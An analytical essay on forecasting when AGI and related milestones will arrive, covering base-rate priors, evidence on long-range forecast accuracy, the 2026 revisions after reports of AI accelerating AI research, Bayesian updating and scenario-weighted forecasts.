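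Uncertainty about the rate matters most for the long waits. In the third row, the average rate is still 0.2 and the chance for the first year hardly changes, but the top of the interval rises from 15 years to 115. Failure also becomes evidence about the rate, which it never is with a fair die. After ten years without success, the higher rate looks very unlikely, and the forecaster's average estimate of the rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.03.

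### Setting a rate for AGI

Tom Davidson's 2021 report applies this reasoning to AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and computing power researchers have used, and that they haven't yet built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is.

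The traditional answer is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1 in n + 2. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten.

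He replaces the 50% with a more sensible starting figure, 1 in N. After n years of failure, the chance for the following year is 1 in N + n. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for N was 300. After 64 years without AGI, this makes the chance of achieving it in the next 16 years, by 2036, 16/379, or about 4%. The chance is 9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000.

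The answer depends mostly on N, and the evidence for N is thin. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years, but he picked them because they succeeded. How often technology has transformed work and society suggests a starting chance below 1 in 130. The figure of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

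One of his conclusions doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If AGI always looked hard, decades of failure are unsurprising and provide only weak evidence. Sixty-four years of failure only reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance in the near future therefore can't justify it by AI's long history of disappointment, and has to believe that, from the start, AGI looked likely to take many centuries.

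Counting calendar years ignores how quickly the field has grown, so Davidson also tried counting research effort, treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with roughly 4% for American research overall, so attempts were accumulating unusually fast, and the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. Counting increases in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system gave about 15%. Davidson then combined the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

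Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* describes the model as a series of yearly attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success. A LessWrong reader of this explainer objected that AGI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the result "useless". That goes too far, because Davidson chooses the starting figure so that dividing the same decades into months instead of years makes no real difference. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his own.

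Another reader of Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the estimate was too low. The reader argued that interest in AI timing grows as AGI approaches, so a person asking the question probably lives shortly before it arrives. But the same argument would have been wrong in every earlier AI boom.

The most serious limitation, which Davidson states himself, is that the method deliberately leaves out any evidence about how close AI is to the goal. Repeating the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2026, with 70 years of failure and ten to go, gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. This is lower than the 2020 estimate because the only new evidence the calculation uses is six more years without AGI. The result is unsuitable as a forecast, but it is a reasonable starting point for someone who then accounts for everything that has happened since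 GPT-3.

### How quickly accuracy fades

The waiting-time model implies that forecasts of single events should get vaguer with distance, and researchers have tried to measure how quickly. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the best-known tests. His first project asked experts about world politics, mostly one to five years ahead. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often repeat as if accuracy had reached chance. Muehlhauser (2019) checked the scores for Open Philanthropy's *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* and found that accuracy differed less between short and longer forecasts than he had assumed.

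Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months. A year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the wrong side of 50% about as often as the right side. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this fits a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, though one-year results may not hold for ten-year forecasts.

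He also looked at old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, but learned very little from them. Many were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer counts. Most gave no probabilities. Few included a simple baseline method for comparison, so a high score might only mean the questions were easy. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, and it had many of the same problems.

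Better evidence came from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored answers to some of Tetlock's oldest questions. These asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, that various borders would change. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.25 and perfect forecasts would score 0.

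Error grew as forecasts looked further ahead on both nuclear proliferation and borders, but 2.5 times as fast for borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Specialists in borders had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Some of the growth in error came from the questions getting harder, because change becomes more common over a longer period and so harder to predict. About 23% of the border questions had seen a change after 25 years. Someone who knew that figure in advance and gave it as the answer to every question would have had an average error of about 0.17. The forecasters averaged about 0.15, so they still had some skill at 25 years, though not much.

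Forecasters also tended to underestimate how much risk builds up over time. With a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasters whose five-year figure was 10% or higher gave figures for later years that were too low. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance in the next five years may be making the same mistake if they give it only 20% over the next 25.

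The study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, and when they do, years of visible tension or construction often come first. Scientific discoveries come with much less warning, so the results probably overstate how well anyone can date one.

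### Experts who were nearly there

Even the people making a discovery can badly misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and in 1903 they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a pioneer of nuclear physics, called the idea of getting useful energy from the atom "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

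Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that a breakthrough feels much the same to almost everyone whether it is fifty years away or two. People who say "fifty years" often mean only that they can't see how to do it. Most experts also judge from what they themselves know and the tools of their own time, but the date of a discovery depends on what the best-informed people know. Rutherford's generation split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles, so a nuclear power station must have seemed absurd. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead.

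He once tested this at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One answer was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a system had reached about 70%.

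The historical cases are striking, but they are a biased sample. People remember what Wright said because he was wrong, and nobody collects the many occasions when an engineer said "fifty years" and it took fifty or more. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said such things when they were true. The cases show that expert pessimism is weak evidence that something is far away, and Herbert Simon's forecasts show that optimism is equally weak evidence that it is near. But they can't show how often experts make either mistake.

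Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students on their own usually reported it, but most groups of three stayed where they were, apparently because nobody wanted to look frightened. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm, and that people will be able to dispute every sign of its approach until it arrives.

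Grace (2021) replies that hardly any danger, including fire, has an alarm like that. People often ignore real fire alarms. Scientists gradually became worried about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering as ambiguous evidence and arguments built up and a few people were willing to look foolish. She expects evidence about AI to build up the same way, and thinks people should assess it as it comes, allowing for everyone's reluctance to seem afraid.

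I find no real contradiction between their views on evidence.

Both expect the signs to be ambiguous and differ mainly over how well people will respond to them. For dating a discovery, it is more useful to ask who can see the signs and how early. The Wrights had a glider they could steer by late 1902, a year before their first powered flight, but few other people knew how good it was. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and even then Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would follow. In both cases the signs were real, but they appeared only one to four years ahead, and mostly insiders saw them.

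### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics is the best modern case, because forecasters had made numerical predictions about it beforehand. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In 2025, Todd put the chance of AI solving a problem on that level by December 2027 at 7%.

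The two forecasts are nearly the same, though they sound very different. A median wait of 29 years implies a constant hazard rate of about 0.024 a year, which gives a 7% chance within three years. The historical record gives a similar figure. If each of the six remaining problems had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, the chance that anyone, human or machine, would solve at least one within three years was about 10%. The chance should have been lower, since the Clay Institute chose its problems for their difficulty, unlike the conjectures AI Impacts chose.

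In September 2026 OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had already settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. By October, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems.

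Those other results show that the forecasters weren't just unlucky. If Navier–Stokes had been the only problem solved, Todd could have defended his 7% estimate, since events with a 7% chance do happen. But hundreds of solutions within a few months can't all be flukes. AI had begun solving open problems at a rate far above anything in the historical record, and most forecasters had assumed it wouldn't.

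Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He didn't expect AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He could have avoided the first error by the end of 2025, when a logistic curve fitted to the FrontierMath scores already projected about 91% by September 2026. The second was harder to avoid because nobody had enough examples of AI solving major open problems to work out what a benchmark score implied about them. Even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would not have shown when AI would solve one.

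Eric Schmidt deserves credit for foreseeing the breakthroughs, but a single correct forecast is weak evidence about whether other people could have copied his method. When enough people make bold predictions, someone will usually be right.

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have done better than 7% by treating the rate as unknown. Suppose they thought skill on benchmarks was equally likely to carry over to research or not. If it did, some Millennium Prize problem would be solved at a rate of 0.5 a year, and if not, the rate would stay at 0.024. They would then have put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at about 34%. The 0.5 is invented, and a cautious person might have chosen 0.2, which gives 19%. With either forecast, the outcome would have been much less surprising than at 7%.

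Forecasters would have done better to ask how many open problems AI would solve than when it would solve a famous one. An AI system can try thousands of problems at once, which no mathematician can. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Even a 1% success rate would have produced around 40 results. A forecaster in 2025 who expected even modest research ability could therefore have predicted with some confidence that AI would solve many problems, while having almost no idea which ones.

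## Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives

A forecaster who gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and then saw it happen in 2026, has to decide how much of the rest of the forecast to change. The AI Futures Project has one of the best records of this kind of revision, because it publishes new dates every few months and explains why it changed them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it moved its dates later, then earlier, and then much earlier. Some other forecasters thought the last change was overdue, while others thought it was an overreaction.

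### Nineteen months of dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its authors' medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s.

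The project has since forecast narrower milestones. The automated coder milestone involves only software engineering, while the superhuman AI researcher milestone is harder because it covers all of AI research.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
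| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | "Likely" in 2027 |

The first revision was a delay of more than a year, given that an automated coder should arrive before or early in an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project attributed the delay mostly to a new forecasting model, published in December 2025, which assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. The project also calculated that, at the 65% pace it measured in February 2026, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the transition further.

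In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier and gave four reasons. They switched to METR's revised time-horizon data, added newly tested models, and cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. The first three reasons come from one series of measurements, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

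By August the project wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing the required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

wait = log₂((target − 1) / (current − 1)) × doubling time

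Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the target would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current figure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR experiment had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and a figure of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider that experiment unreliable because many developers refused to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away.

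A third method used AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue can appear to accelerate even when no single company's growth is speeding up. Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

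The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. They still disagreed a lot about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that one would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Forecasters had been guessing at current uplift from surveys and public benchmarks. METR then got a much closer look. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that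 METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

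The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR could explain the drop by supposing that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

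Readers can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome news of rapid progress. Its chief executive had also just called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the same news was useful for that purpose. METR's independence makes it less likely that either motive shaped the conclusions, though Anthropic chose what outsiders could see.

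Other people have interpreted the public scores differently. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that one large jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted it well. On that reading, part of the doubling was a single event. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began that year, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up like this until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

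I think that is the best public alternative to METR's explanation, because it accounts for both the size and the timing of the speedup.

METR may have ruled it out with evidence that Anthropic removed. An outsider has to decide how far to trust METR on that.

### A result the model had put below 4%

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Lifland and colleagues used that figure when they published new dates on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. In August, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the project's most aggressive. In December 2025, the assumption that AI would help little before it could fully automate coding had pushed the dates back. That assumption now looked like the mistake.

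The project revised its forecast in two ways. It extrapolated several simple trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI could handle, and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. It also reran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. When the project also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later again, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

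Keeping only the simulated futures that match the new evidence is a sound way to update a forecast if the evidence is accurate and the model is roughly right. But when fewer than one simulation in 25 matches, those that do mostly have extreme settings, and a forecaster should also consider whether the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked into this and reached no firm conclusion. They said they had written quickly and might have made errors.

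In the end, they judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The project calls this milestone top-expert-dominating AI.

Some arithmetic explains why a speedup of 1.7 alarmed people. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If better methods alone have to double overall progress, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better methods, because researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Several months of faster progress have also used up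 the easier ideas, so Cotra's rough guess for the labour speedup today is tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speedup. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

### Would Anthropic give up 91% of its compute?

Two weeks after publishing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a large labour speedup has consequences hardly anyone would accept. His explainer had put a sevenfold speedup into Greenblatt's model of software progress (labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45). In this model, since 7^0.55 is about 2.9, a company with that speedup could lose 91% of its research compute and still progress as fast as it would with all its compute and no AI (0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9). By a similar calculation,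 it would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same model, those answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

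The trade-off question is better than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them give something up. Other evidence suggests that people overstate speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. In the Anthropic polls that gave the twelvefold figure, staff responded with emoji in a chat channel.

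But 1.3 is probably too low for Anthropic. It measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, and it comes from a different company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI does tend to write long code. A figure between 2 and 7 would fit most of this evidence, but that range is too wide to help a forecaster much.

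Tadepalli also thinks that METR underrated experimental compute. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but it didn't rule out extra compute for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend implied, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even without any help from AI.

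Tadepalli's two alternatives together still don't produce a doubling, because multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4. That is also METR's estimate when it included all developers, so his account fits well if 1.4 is the right measurement but leaves a large gap if 1.9 is. He expects that the true labour speedup was somewhat higher than OpenAI's survey implies.

Tadepalli's next piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Its public models had been far behind six months earlier, but by November Gemini 4 had nearly caught up. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, the company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. The recovery is evidence against the idea that one laboratory is already building a permanent lead, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up research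 in general, since DeepMind's researchers use AI too.

The remaining objection applies even if METR's findings are all correct. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, but the project's forecast of AI that matches top experts in every field requires a further step. People who expect that step to take decades usually think it is limited by something outside AI research, such as collecting data on how lawyers or surgeons handle difficult cases, so METR's findings should not change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the usual reply that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build whatever came next. That may be true, but it was just as plausible before November. A forecaster could reasonably move the predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher much earlier and the date for the broader milestone by less.

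### OpenAI's curve bends

Two weeks after the project's revision, forecasters got data from a second company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. Cotra and Denain estimated the sevenfold acceleration since February 2026 by fitting two straight lines with a break between them. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so it did not cause the bend.

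A forecaster can't easily convert this striking bend into a date, because loss had been a poor guide to ability during the previous two years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. This time progress on loss has sped up, but progress on the capability indices has not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how well models use additional output. A benchmark score partly reflects how much a model gains from writing out more reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

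The bend may also have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president had said that the model released around the time of the bend brought together two years of research. If gw is right, the curve shows OpenAI catching up on delayed work, most of which human researchers could have done. METR's article should have discussed that possibility, as gw complains.

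### How far one report should move a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how much to revise a forecast. A forecaster starts with a probability for each of several models of the world, then multiplies each probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that model were true.

Suppose a forecaster in August was 80% confident in a model like Kokotajlo's, which gave a 4% chance to the speedup METR later reported. The other 20% was on a rival model in which AI speeds up research sooner, and which gave it 40%. The project published the 4%, as an upper limit, and the other numbers are invented. After the report,

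probability of the rival = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.080 / 0.112 ≈ 71%

The result was ten times as likely under the rival model as under the old one, so the rival's odds rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4. The old model still has a 29% probability, so it isn't refuted.

This calculation treats the speedup as a fact, but the forecaster has only a report of one. Suppose METR would certainly report a real speedup of this size, but would also have a 10% chance of reporting one when there was none. The probability of the report is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10, or about 14%, under the old model and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 46%, under the rival. The report is now only about 3.4 times as likely under the rival as under the old model, so the rival's probability rises to 46% instead of 71%.

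The last column of the table adds the assumption that a superhuman AI researcher has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 if the speedup is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Before the report, that forecaster would have put the chance of a 2027 arrival at about 26%.

| Chance of a false alarm | Probability of the rival model | Probability that the speedup is real | Chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
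|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| 5% | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| 10% | 46% | 56% | 51% |
| 20% | 36% | 39% | 41% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% greatly weakens the conclusion, because the forecaster thought a real speedup was unlikely to begin with. The rate could easily be higher, since the figure of 1.7 depends on both the doubling and the 80% share being about right. Estimates of the doubling range from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods of analysis, and METR calls its judgement about the share substantially uncertain.

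The table may also explain much of the disagreement among forecasters. The AI Futures Project called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance not far under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Two people who agree completely about how AI research works could differ by that much because one trusts METR's unpublished evidence more.

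OpenAI's loss data should move the forecaster less. If OpenAI would probably have fixed its pretraining with or without much help from AI, the bend was nearly as probable under one model as under the other. If it was 1.2 times as probable under the rival model, a forecaster who had put that model at 71% would move to 75%.

A forecaster should not update twice on the same evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the people who made large revisions in November were right to do so, but should have made them months earlier. That criticism is fair for anyone who believed Anthropic's figures, but METR's outside check was new information for those who had discounted the figures because the company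 was assessing itself.

### When revisions are too large

Tadepalli's last complaint is that people have revised their forecasts strongly in response to signs of fast progress and hardly at all in response to signs of slow progress. A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect their next revision to go in a particular direction. If they expect to hold a 60% probability next month, they already have the reasons for 60% and should forecast 60% today.

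*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, tests whether forecasters revise correctly by comparing how much their probabilities move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster starts from a correct probability and revises it correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

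Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Since the average of q must equal p, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q², which is the same amount. Someone who changes their mind a lot should therefore, on average, be getting closer to certainty. If they keep swinging back and forth and end up no surer, they are probably reacting to noise.

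Consider a forecaster whose probability for some event by a fixed date goes 50%, 30%, 60%, 35%, 65%. The movement is

0.20² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² ≈ 0.28

Uncertainty has fallen by 0.02, from 0.25 to about 0.23. The forecaster's estimates have moved more than twelve times that amount, which looks like clear overreaction.

A forecast that moves more than its uncertainty falls doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted, because the two are equal only on average. Suppose a forecaster at 30% is waiting for a report. There is a one-in-three chance that the report will be alarming and correctly move them to 70%. Otherwise, it will correctly move them to 10%, so the expected forecast remains 30%. Movement is the squared change in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. After an alarming report, movement is 0.16 and uncertainty doesn't fall, because 70%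 is exactly as uncertain as 30%. After a reassuring report, movement is 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.12. Weighted by the chance of each report, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.08.

Four surprising but accurate pieces of news could also produce the path with four swings. To show overreaction, a critic would need to find the same pattern across many questions, preferably unrelated ones. Fifty people revising their AGI dates in November 2026 would not be enough, because they were all responding to the same report.

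Nobody can yet run the test on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The test needs the probability of one event by one deadline, but the project mostly reports median dates. It has also published only a few revisions and changed its main milestone. A small change in a forecast can also shift its median a lot. Lifland's August forecast spread 40% of its probability over the four decades after 2030, so moving a few percentage points from one side of the median to the other could shift it by a year or more. The project has at least revised its dates in both directions, as it reminded readers in April.

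A forecaster can also guard against overreaction by saying in advance what would change their mind. Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work four times as fast, but wrote that if he came to believe it, his median wait for an automated coder would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. He also estimated that such a speedup would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly the AI-driven figure the project later drew from METR's assessment. So a careful forecaster who believed that measurement could have made a very large revision in November and still been doing what they had said they would.

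## Stating and scoring the uncertainty

After revising a forecast, the forecaster has to publish it in a form that others can use and later score. The simplest honest form is a short list of dates with a probability for each. The forecaster can get these probabilities by describing a few scenarios for AI development, estimating the chance of the event in each, and taking a weighted average.

### Three scenarios, one forecast

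Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster wants to say when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. In the slowdown scenario, a shortage of money, chips or ideas holds progress back, or governments do. In the present-trend scenario, AI keeps improving at about its 2026 pace. In the acceleration scenario, AI speeds up AI research far more than it does now. The scenarios must not overlap and their weights must add up to 100%. With invented numbers, the calculation for the end of 2027 is

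0.25 × 5% + 0.50 × 15% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 21%

| Scenario | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 25% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Present trend | 50% | 15% | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| Acceleration | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| Combined | | 21% | 39% | 61% | 82% |
| Combined, with weights of 40%, 50% and 10% | | 15% | 29% | 52% | 75% |

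The acceleration scenario contributes more than half of the 21%, though it has only a quarter of the weight. The slowdown scenario contributes about two thirds of the 18% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2035. So people should mostly argue about acceleration if they disagree about 2027, and about a slowdown if they disagree about 2035.

In the last row, 15 percentage points of weight shift from acceleration to slowdown, a change well within the range of reasonable disagreement. The chance for 2027 falls by about a third, and the chance of a wait beyond 2035 rises from 18% to 25%. But the date by which the odds reach even moves by less than a year, from about the end of 2029 to late 2030.

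### Why one date misleads

The present-trend scenario alone and the combined forecast both reach 50% around the end of 2029, but the combined forecast gives a higher chance of arrival in 2027 (21% instead of 15%) and nearly twice the chance of a wait beyond 2035 (18% instead of 10%). Reporting only the 50% date would hide both differences, which would matter to a planner.

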